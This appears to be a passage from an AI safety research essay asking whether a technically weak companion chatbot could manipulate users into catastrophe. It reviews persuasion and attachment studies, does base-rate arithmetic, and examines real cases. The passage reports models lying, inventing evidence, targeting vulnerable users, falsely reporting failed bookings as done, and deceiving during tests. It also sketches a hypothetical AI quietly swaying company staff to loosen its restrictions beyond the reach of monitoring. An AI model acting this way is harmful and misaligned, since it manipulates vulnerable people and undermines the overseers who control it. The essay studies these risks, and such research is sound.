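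With six models, any single correlation could easily be due to chance. Most of the tasks also measured how often a model manipulated rather than how well, so the result is stronger evidence against a general tendency to manipulate than against a general skill. It still makes a single "persuasion score" hard to defend. A developer who shows that Parley negotiates very badly has learned little about whether it could win a lonely person's trust.

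One result from the bargaining game supports the idea that manipulation takes general intelligence. When a large penalty made lying a losing strategy, the five models that reason before they answer almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't, lied about as often as before. Zaman and colleagues think Llama wasn't weighing the penalty against the benefits of lying. If so, a weak model might manipulate people readily but judge badly when to do it.

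### Training a small model to persuade

Small models can learn to be more persuasive to other models. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played the juror, and training rewarded the prosecutor for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction. When that probability started at 10%, the smaller model raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after, and the larger model by 37 before and 86 after.

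The trained prosecutor models also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one, and became worse at recognising invented evidence when asked. Their persuasion improved while a related reasoning skill declined. But they may have learned the quirks of one artificial juror, since they began to use phrases like "I urge you to update your belief", which would probably sound odd to a human jury.

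*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 835 Americans, who read short texts on questions such as whether to keep the penny. The researchers took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was already less likely to refuse requests and trained it on conspiracy websites to remove its remaining refusals. Further training on persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. Texts by GPT-4 were no more persuasive than neutral ones.

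The evidence is too weak to conclude that a small trained model persuades better than a large untrained one. The 0.30 is measured against the conspiracy-trained version, which may have been unusually unpersuasive. Many other experiments have found that models of GPT-4's class do change opinions, so the lack of any effect here may be due to the texts or questions used.

Without special training, larger models are usually more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shifted a simulated listener's views significantly more than smaller models did. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on simulated listeners with realistic personalities and reasons to resist. The best models scored just under 6 out of 9 for their effect on the listener, and the weaker ones scored about 4.

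### Facts and plans

There is good reason to expect persuasion to depend on general ability. In the *Science* experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained themselves. A model that knows more can make more of these claims. Among models with identical chat training, the larger ones were also more accurate. If persuasion mainly consists of supplying relevant facts, Parley's lack of knowledge should make it less persuasive.

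Speed may also have helped models beat expert debaters, but a small model can write quickly too. And people may be persuaded without good facts or sound reasoning. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 192 debates between people and models on a British political topic. Crowdworkers judged the models more persuasive, but the models did substantially worse when the researchers scored the debates by formal rules of argument.

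The explanation that models persuade by supplying information also comes from conversations about public policy. A model that encourages a resentful biologist may need few facts the biologist doesn't already know, and it could offer sympathy without knowing any biology.

Some manipulation requires planning, which is a more serious obstacle for a weak model. Dassanayake and colleagues describe an AI research assistant that earns credibility inside a company, studies what motivates each employee and gradually builds a network of people who argue for loosening its restrictions. This would take both planning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A model that loses track of a long technical task would probably also lose track of a long deception.

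In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, manipulation and deception were the most advanced of the dangerous abilities tested. Progress on such different tasks is hard to compare, but this result suggests that a model's social skill can be more advanced than its technical skill.

### Which models are still technically weak

Some frontier models are too good at hacking for an inability argument to work, whether or not social skill depends on technical skill. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability.

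The question matters most for small open models and for companion chatbots. Dementaviciute and colleagues count the open models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as frontier systems, but smaller ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B are much closer to Parley. Developers of small open models can't rely on refusals, because anyone can download the model and train the refusals away. The argument that such a model is safe therefore rests on what it can do.

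A companion chatbot needs to be pleasant and attentive, and its developer has little reason to teach it biology or hacking. GPT-4o won a devoted following even though its technical skills were far below those of the leading models of 2026. Companion models are therefore the most natural place to look for a system with strong social skills and weak technical ones. Policy debates with paid strangers are a poor test of what makes people attached to these models.

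Better data would come from giving many models the same technical tests that developers use in safety cases and then measuring how far each model influences real people. With *n* models, the uncertainty in a rank correlation near zero is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

so 15 models give a standard error of 0.27, and it would take about 100 to bring it down to 0.1.

A developer like Parley's could learn more from a single weak model. Researchers would remove its refusals, train it to persuade without help from a stronger model, and repeat the hacking and biology tests to confirm it was still weak. Volunteers would then talk to it for several weeks, and researchers would measure whether they did things that took real time or money. If the trained model was still much less persuasive than ordinary human persuaders, the developer could reasonably treat technical weakness as evidence of social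 weakness in similar models. If it became as persuasive as skilled humans while still failing the technical tests, the developer would have to test influence over people directly.

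## One conversation or a campaign across many

Most experiments so far have measured the effect of one conversation, but some of Parley's users talk to it every day. People who worry about this often treat two questions as one. The first is whether influence on a person builds up over weeks, which could happen even if the model has no plan. The second is whether a model could keep a hidden aim across sessions and adapt its approach as it got to know the person. A technically weak model might influence people more and more over time without being able to run anything like a campaign.

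### How much of one conversation lasts

Influence can build up across conversations only if some of it lasts from one to the next. Researchers check this by asking people the same questions again later.

| What the AI tried to change | Time until the follow-up | What remained | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories (2024) | Two months | The reduction of about 20% persisted | Dassanayake and colleagues |
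| Support for a presidential candidate | One month | About a third of the effect | Vargiu and Nai |
| Views on British policy, using GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% of the effect | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Views on British policy, using newer models | 5–10 months | About 14% of the effect | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Gifts to charity | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect | Hackenburg and colleagues |

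Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The third of that effect that remained after a month would be a little over one point, which is not much. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study, reports that changes in moral judgments lasted at least two weeks.

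The longest follow-up comes from the comparison of AI with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. The researchers had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little more caution than the main results.

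Most of the effect disappeared, but it is surprising that a 14-minute chat with a stranger left any trace after ten months. The lasting trace also makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, so the loss seems to slow down. However, this comparison draws on different models and studies.

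The fading of persuasion reduces the risk more when the harm takes longer to carry out. A biologist who needs months to make a pathogen must stay persuaded or have someone keep renewing the motive, whereas an engineer could copy secret files an hour after the conversation.

A simple formula shows why nobody can work out the effect of daily use from these figures. Suppose each conversation moves a person by *e* points, and a share *r* of the total survives until the next one. After many conversations the total approaches

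$$\frac{e}{1-r}$$

With *e* = 10 and one conversation a month, if 40% of the effect remains after each month, the total is about 17 points. With daily conversations and the same monthly rate of loss, *r* is about 0.97 and the total is about 330 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Later conversations must therefore add less than the first, but the formula doesn't show how much less.

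Answering that requires experiments in which a model tries to persuade the same people repeatedly, and few exist. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset from one such experiment, in which people had a persuasive conversation with an AI each week for four weeks. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests that studies may need many interactions, because a few are unlikely to change a strongly held view. Almost everyone presumably feels this strongly about not hurting people.

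### What weeks of conversation do

The evidence about attachment is better. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

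People found the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. But their attachment grew over the same period. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. At the end, 44% spent extra time saying goodbye to the AI, about twice the odds after a single conversation.

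For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the AI grew while their liking for it fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

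None of this shows that people would obey a dangerous request from the AI, because it never made one. They also felt less understood by it as the weeks passed, which seems at odds with deep trust. But the study's measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice, and people who discussed emotional subjects scored higher on it than those who discussed politics, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth.

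People became attached to Llama 3.1 70B even though it is far weaker than the leading models, so a model evidently doesn't need strong technical skills to create attachment. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, so extreme warmth isn't needed either.

The trial also gives some evidence that repetition can change a belief. After a month, people who had a warm version believed 4.9 points more strongly that AI systems really are conscious than people who had a cold one. After a single conversation the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily have been chance. The researchers didn't assign people at random between the two trials, so the comparison is only suggestive.

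Most other studies also found that the relationship changes with time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves over successive sessions, whichever version they had. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found that general attitudes to chatbots stayed largely stable, but its friendly conversations took place over only five days.

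Regular use of AI may also weaken the influence of other people, who might otherwise talk someone out of a terrible idea. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title. The study randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic AI (one that flatters and agrees), a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and emotional support from AI shifted their preferences even when they hadn't chosen that support.

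*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less contact with people and lower well-being. This is weaker evidence, because people who are already withdrawing from others may turn to a companion for that reason, and because only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

### What a campaign would require

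In all these trials, the researchers decided when and for how long people talked, and the model was not trying to lead anyone towards a hidden goal over several weeks. A deliberate campaign would require more of the model.

| Requirement | What a product can supply | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Saved chats and notes about the user | People notice it, but it adds little to attachment |
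| A stable goal | Standing instructions at the start of every chat | Models pursue hidden goals within one conversation |
| A picture of the person | Saved personal details | Tailoring arguments adds little in short experiments |
| Good timing | Reminders and messages that the AI sends first | The trials used fixed schedules, so they don't test it |
| Recovery from setbacks | Very little | Models have improved at long tasks, but this says little about long deceptions |
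| Consistency between copies | A shared memory | The trials with people don't test it |

Current products meet the memory requirement more fully than any other, but memory's effects in the four-week trial were mostly too small to detect. Kirk and colleagues gave some versions of the AI access to each person's earlier chats, and people rated those versions' memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for versions without access. Memory made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend. But even without memory, people rated the warm versions about 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so users may imagine some of the familiarity. Memory might have much larger effects if a model used it to pursue a goal.

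An AI system can keep the same goal across conversations without storing it in memory. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro its hidden goals through instructions, and a company or a criminal could repeat such instructions at the start of every session. A misaligned system would have acquired its goal in training, so the goal would be present in every conversation.

Products also make it easier to learn about a person, but how much this helps persuasion is uncertain. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64). The models had at most the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. A daily user may reveal debts, grudges and fears. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were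 significantly more persuasive, so the benefit may depend on which facts the model has.

A campaign is also likely to go wrong at some point. If the target gets suspicious, consults a friend or stops replying, the model has to notice and try something else. Dassanayake and colleagues judged in 2025 that leading models still struggled with long-term planning. That is probably out of date for the best models, given the long tasks that Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 can do. But failure is usually easier to detect in a software task, which gives clear signs such as error messages, than in a conversation, where a person who has stopped trusting a chatbot may only become more polite.

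Using several copies of a model creates another difficulty, because their stories have to match. If one copy tells an employee that a security check is broken and another says it works, the deception fails. Without a shared memory, each copy would have to predict on its own what the others would do. Dassanayake and colleagues count this ability as part of strategic planning and treat it as something developers should test.

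Products can supply some of these requirements, so a test of the bare model can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Dassanayake and colleagues want developers to leave a margin for later additions such as tools and further training. If Parley failed every test of long manipulation because it forgot each conversation, those failures would be poor support for a general claim of inability, since anyone running the model could give it a file of notes.

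### Whether poor planning rules out serious manipulation

The argument that Parley plans too badly to manipulate anyone into a catastrophe is a good one against long, elaborate schemes, but weaker against simpler attempts. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that a model with limited planning ability but a sophisticated understanding of people might still manipulate them effectively in short interactions. Blackmail can take a single message if the model already has something to reveal. The model also doesn't need to arrange repeated contact with someone who uses it every day.

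Training can also make planning unnecessary, because it rewards the replies that succeed. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Williams and colleagues, who found that models trained to earn good ratings from users learned to manipulate vulnerable ones, giving them harmful encouragement while behaving appropriately with the rest. But a model trained this way learns whatever earns good ratings, so it would cause a catastrophe only by accident.

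Poor planning therefore doesn't rule out serious manipulation in general. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this kind of indirect argument weaker than a direct test, because it assumes the developer has thought of every way manipulation could work.

### Many copies pushing the same way

Influence could also add up across people. Every copy of Parley has had the same training, so if one copy tends to nudge its users in some direction, the others probably do too, even if they don't communicate or have a goal.

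Human persuaders partly cancel each other out because they want different things. Suppose each of *n* people hears from a different persuader, who moves them by *s* points in a random direction. The average opinion then typically moves by only about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a million people each shift by 2 points in random, independent directions, the average typically moves by about 0.002 points. If every persuader pushes the same way, the average moves by the full 2 points. A tendency too weak to matter in any one conversation could then decide a close vote.

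The rise in belief in AI consciousness is a small example of such a push. The researchers made the warm versions friendlier but didn't tell them to argue that AI is conscious, and the average belief still rose. Models from different companies may share the tendency. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

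But a shared disposition doesn't always move opinion in one direction. A model that agrees with everyone would push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, and the average might not change. All its users would hear fewer objections to their views, which would do little to swing an election but could make people with dangerous ideas more confident in them.

A small average shift would also be hard to turn into a catastrophe. It would have to change a decision with terrible consequences, such as whether a country goes to war, while rival campaigns, journalists and events were all influencing the same decision.

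Dassanayake and colleagues imagine a deliberate campaign against safety restrictions inside an AI company. Copies of a model that merely tended to tell staff what they wanted to hear could have a similar effect if most of the staff wanted to hear that a check was unnecessary. No single conversation would look like an attack, so monitoring designed to spot unusual events might miss the shift in staff opinion.

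The similarity between copies also helps the developer, because a test of one copy is informative about all of them. A small shift is expensive to measure, though. To detect a difference of *d* points between two groups whose answers have a standard deviation of σ, researchers need roughly

$$\frac{16\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

people in each group. If σ is 25 points, 400 people per group are enough to detect a shift of 5 points, but a shift of half a point takes 40,000. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce these numbers. Even a study that large could miss the behaviour Williams and colleagues found, because a model that treats most users well and encourages only the vulnerable ones may barely change the average.

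## Rare susceptible and well-placed people among very many users

A chatbot could have almost no effect on its average user and still cause a catastrophe. Suppose it has a billion users and moves ten of them from 0 to 100 on a 100-point scale of support for some terrible act. The average across all users rises by a millionth of a point, which no experiment could detect, but one of the ten might be a biologist who works with a dangerous pathogen. A small average effect therefore does not limit the harm, and the developer needs to estimate how many users are likely to be both this susceptible and able to do serious damage.

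### The arithmetic

Four numbers matter:

- *N*, the number of users;
- *s*, the share who are susceptible (far easier than average for an AI system to influence);
- *w*, the share who are well placed (able to do great harm with a single decision);
- *p*, the chance that someone who is both susceptible and well placed commits a harmful act because of the model over some period, such as a year.

The expected number of harmful acts is *N* × *s* × *w* × *p*. If one person's act has no bearing on anyone else's, the chance of at least one is

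$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - e^{-Nswp}$$

This splits up two numbers from the earlier formula for new threats. The number of people able but unwilling to cause a catastrophe is now *Nw*, and the chance that the model makes one of them willing is *sp*.

In a hypothetical example, a service has a billion users. One user in 1,000 is susceptible, one in 100,000 is well placed, and one in 100 of those who are both commits a harmful act. That gives a million susceptible users, of whom ten are well placed, and the expected number of harmful acts is 0.1. The table shows the results if the share of susceptible users is ten times lower or higher.

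| Share susceptible | People both susceptible and well placed | Expected acts | Chance of at least one act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | About 63% |

A tenfold change in any of the other three numbers would have the same effect. Some acts would fail, and if only one in ten led to a catastrophe, the middle row would give about 1%, as in the earlier example.

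Uncertainty about *s* makes the overall chance of an act higher than the middle row's figure, because the bottom row raises the average much more than the top row lowers it. If the three rows are equally likely, the overall chance is their average, about 25%.

User numbers vary widely between services. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) gives more than 750 million active users for Gemini and an estimated 18 to 30 million for Claude. The companion service Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). With the other numbers from the middle row, a service with 40 million users would have a 0.4% chance of a harmful act, and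 Parley would have a 0.05% chance if it had five million users.

So a small service might stay below the threshold because it has few users. That would support a claim limited to one deployment, but not an absolute claim, because Parley could become very popular. People who seek out a companion chatbot may also be more susceptible than the average user of a general assistant, and a tenfold increase in *s* would cancel out a tenfold decrease in *N*.

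### How many users show signs of distress

Nobody seems to have measured *s*. The nearest evidence concerns people who are in distress or losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show such signs in a given week:

- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent;
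- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure meant roughly 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each. All three shares are close to the one in 1,000 in the hypothetical example, but they measure something different from *s*.

OpenAI counted signs of distress whatever their cause, and many of these people would presumably have been unwell without ChatGPT. The groups it counted also overlap. Detecting something so rare produces many false alarms. If one user in 10,000 had a condition and a detector wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the rest, it would flag about ten people without the condition for each person who had it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, points out that OpenAI's analysis was automated and has not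 been peer reviewed. On the other hand, a weekly figure misses anyone whose crisis came in a different week, so the share over a year could be higher. OpenAI's February 2026 update gave no newer figures.

More fundamentally, being in distress isn't the same as being ready to act for an AI. Someone who is planning suicide may have no wish to hurt anyone else, and someone with severe paranoia may distrust the chatbot too. Severe illness can also make it hard to carry out a complicated plan, which would lower *p* even as it raised *s*. And a person may be susceptible without being ill, because they are lonely, resentful or very ambitious. Of OpenAI's three groups, the people with heightened attachment are probably closest to what *s* is meant to measure, though a person can be very attached to a chatbot and still refuse to commit a crime for it.

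Hospital records give a much smaller number for a narrower problem. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They think this agrees with OpenAI's figures, but the comparison is weak because OpenAI counted users in a single week, while they counted patients over more than three years. They could also find only patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, and many clinicians probably never asked about chatbot use.

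In 18 of the 28 cases in the records, the chatbot seems to have amplified symptoms the patient already had, and in only three does it seem to have set off new ones in someone previously healthy. This fits the idea that chatbots more often strengthen a tendency than create one. Of the 28 interactions, 24 appeared in the records after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. More people were using chatbots by then, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o was to blame. But if flattery makes people easier to influence, an update that makes a model more flattering could raise *s* for every user at once.

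*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) describes 185 survey reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots. Because the survey collected only reports of harm, it can't show how common such harm is. Delusions were present in 102 reports, and the most common theme, in 47 of them, was a belief that the AI was conscious. This belief matters more here than most delusions because it could give someone a reason to act on the AI's behalf. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine an AI system that convinces employees that it deserves moral concern and needs freedom from its restrictions, and they point out that these employees could act in completely good faith.

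### What people do with a chatbot's advice

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring influence. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that someone ends up with false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

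| What the ratings covered | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| The user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| The AI confirmed delusions or made things up (severe potential to distort reality) | 0.076% |
| The user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| The user showed signs of having acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it. The severe ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but one step on the four-step scale separates moderate from severe.

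These are shares of conversations, and converting them into shares of users requires knowing how the cases cluster. If someone had 200 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.048% chance of leaving them with a distorted belief, they would have about a 9% chance of at least one such conversation that year. If the same few users account for most of the cases, the share of users affected would be far smaller.

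Some users did more or less what the chatbot told them. Some asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, then came back for the next step after each reply. Others called the AI "Master" or something similar and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Conversations in which users treated the AI as an authority, or were strongly attached to it, were more likely to show signs that the user had actually been affected.

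This is the best evidence here that a few people will hand their decisions over to a chatbot. But they had usually chosen the aim themselves, and sending an awkward text is very different from releasing a pathogen. The study also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent. This was reasonable for its purpose, since the researchers didn't think a model should empower such users, but it leaves little evidence about resentful people with violent ideas, who matter most to an inability argument.

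OpenAI says a 2025 update cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Such updates make real users safer, but they give little support to an argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm, because they change how often it encourages people's delusions without showing that it can't.

### A model that learns whom to target

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but a model could raise it by treating susceptible people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that a model can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

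The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or being violent. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

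In a more realistic version, most users preferred sensible advice and a small minority rewarded encouragement. The descriptions of that minority implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves and to encourage only them. The targeting showed little sign of weakening as the minority got smaller.

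When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests missed the manipulation, and the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the manipulation, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. In a separate setting, a ticket-booking assistant had learned to falsely tell users that failed bookings had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful training examples, the assistant mostly stopped lying but began steering people away from booking.

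The experiment matters for Parley because an 8-billion-parameter model, though technically weak, could still tell which users to treat differently. But Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so they can't show that real people would have rewarded the chatbot's encouragement or acted on it. There is some evidence that real people reward similar behavior, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs up than usual.

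Because this kind of training rewards only good ratings, it wouldn't teach a model to prefer a biologist to a bookkeeper. A misaligned system seeking a biologist's help would have to tell the two apart itself, though many users tell chatbots what they do for a living.

### Whether well-placed people are less susceptible

Multiplying *s* by *w* assumes that well-placed people are exactly as susceptible as everyone else. Without that assumption, the expected number of acts is

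$$N \times w \times s_w \times p$$

where *s<sub>w</sub>* is the share of well-placed users who are susceptible. In the hypothetical example there are 10,000 well-placed users, and it makes no difference how susceptible the other 999,990,000 are. OpenAI's figures and the Claude study are useful only as far as they carry over to those 10,000.

There are good reasons to expect a lower share of susceptible people among the well-placed. Besides the vetting and watchful colleagues already mentioned, many of them have demanding jobs and may use AI mostly for work. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. However, this compares topics rather than people, and the same engineer may ask about both code and a divorce. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals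 through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship. Those adults very likely include some biologists and army officers.

The hospital study shows the limits of vetting. A check for earlier psychosis would have missed 17 of the 28 patients, because they were in their first episode when they used the chatbot. A broader check might have caught more of them, since 24 of the 28 had a history of outpatient treatment.

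Some well-placed people may be more exposed than average because they use AI so heavily. Staff at AI companies are the clearest example. Dassanayake and colleagues expect people in many roles and at every level of an AI company to work with the system it deploys internally, and they suspect that a small fraction of these ambitious employees might weaken the company's security for an extreme personal reward. Members of the British House of Commons also appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to a source that Sharma and colleagues cite.

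People in closely vetted jobs are probably less susceptible than the average user, but there is no obvious reason to assume this of staff at AI companies. In the hypothetical example, the difference would have to be large to support the developer's case. If one act in ten leads to a catastrophe, the developer would have to show that only about one of the 10,000 well-placed users is susceptible just to reach the 0.1% threshold.

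### People with little power

Nearly all susceptible people can do very little harm. The formula already accounts for this, since only ten of the million susceptible users in the example are well placed. This limits the risk when a catastrophe requires a rare skill or kind of access, but limits it less if several susceptible people can pool what they have.

A sceptic can also use the large number of ordinary users to check *p*. Almost anyone can commit a violent crime without special access. If a million people were susceptible and one in 100 of them committed one each year because of a chatbot, there would be 10,000 such crimes a year. It is hard to believe nobody would have noticed. So either far fewer than one person in 1,000 is susceptible, or far fewer than one in 100 of them would act, at least with today's chatbots.

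This is good evidence that the example's numbers are too high for chatbots as people use them now. Like the lack of a visible effect on elections, it is weaker evidence about what a chatbot could do if it tried.

### Decisions that take several people

Institutions often require two or more people to approve a dangerous step. If those people really do decide independently, this protects against rare susceptibility extremely well. Put the 10,000 well-placed users into 5,000 pairs, and suppose that both members of a pair have to act. The chance that both are susceptible is one in a million, and the chance that both then act is one in 10,000. The expected number of harmful acts falls from 0.1 to

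$$5{,}000 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-4} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

which is one in two million.

But the second person may not decide independently. Suppose the first person can persuade or deceive the second in 1 of 20 cases. The expected number of acts is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which gives a chance of about 0.5%. That is 20 times lower than without the rule, but 10,000 times higher than with two independent decisions.

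Requiring a second person's approval protects best when that person has separate information, can refuse without being punished, and checks the request instead of trusting a colleague. It doesn't help where one person can act alone, such as an employee who can copy files, a biologist who can take a sample home, or a leader whose orders nobody else has to approve. It also protects less when everyone relies on the same AI system. If two officials ask the same assistant whether a warning of an attack is genuine, they may both get the same wrong answer, and the second approval then adds little protection.

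## What AI systems have already obtained from people

Nobody knows the real numbers for that calculation, but people outside experiments have already given AI systems loyalty, labour and public support. In one case, a chatbot also encouraged a man who was planning to kill the Queen. Nearly all of these people could do only limited harm, but their cases are relevant to two premises of the argument from influence: that words alone can get someone to do something terrible, and that a system can be good at influencing people but bad at technical work.

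It matters who held the goal in each case. A user may bring a goal to a chatbot that goes along with it. An operator (the person or organisation running the system) may set a task, and the system may then choose on its own to pressure somebody. Or the system may pursue a goal that nobody gave it. A system counts as holding a goal if it keeps steering towards some outcome and changes its approach when something gets in the way. A system without a goal can influence people just as strongly, but nobody is directing that influence towards an outcome.

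| Case | What the system got | From whom | Who held the goal | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot and a would-be assassin, 2021 | Love and trust | Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19 | The user | An armed break-in at Windsor Castle, with nobody hurt |
| "Spiral" personas, 2025 | Posts, websites and campaigning for AI rights | Chatbot users, mostly of GPT-4o | Disputed | False beliefs and compulsive use |
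| The return of GPT-4o, 2025 | Its own reinstatement | Attached users, and then OpenAI | The users, as far as anyone can tell | None clear |
| A coding agent's attack on a volunteer, 2026 | Sympathy | Strangers online | The operator set the task, and the agent apparently chose the attack | An attack on one man's reputation |
| False identities in a security test, 2026 | Nothing, because he refused | A software maintainer | The testers set the task, and the agent chose to deceive | None found |

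### A companion that went along with a plan

On Christmas morning in 2021, Chail was in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. For most of that month he had been talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. The judge, Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, set out how the plan and the conversations fitted together:

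- **Early 2021.** Chail forms the plan, mainly as revenge for a massacre in Amritsar in 1919. He applies for jobs that might bring him closer to the royal family.
- **9 November.** He buys the crossbow.
- **2 December.** He joins Replika.
- **5 December.** He tells Sarai that he is an assassin and asks whether she still loves him.
- **11 December.** He says he will probably die. Sarai says she wants to prevent that, and that his purpose is to live.
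- **22 December.** He asks whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and she reassures him that this would be all right.
- **24 December.** He says he will die the next day. She says she would never let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death.

Chail had the idea months before he first talked to the chatbot, and he bought the weapon 23 days before that first conversation. Hilliard found that he had also formed the plan before he became psychotic. But the chatbot probably made it easier for him to keep to the plan. Chail told a psychiatrist that being with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether he had been psychotic, but the one instructed by the prosecution also thought the app's supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

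Chail wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. He could confide in the chatbot, which did not argue with him or call the police as a friend might have.

The chatbot also seems to have helped stop him. Chail told the police that he gave up because he remembered it saying that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. A system trying to get the Queen killed would be unlikely to say that. More likely, the chatbot was being affectionate and agreeable, which led it to comfort him when he talked about dying and to reassure him when he talked about killing.

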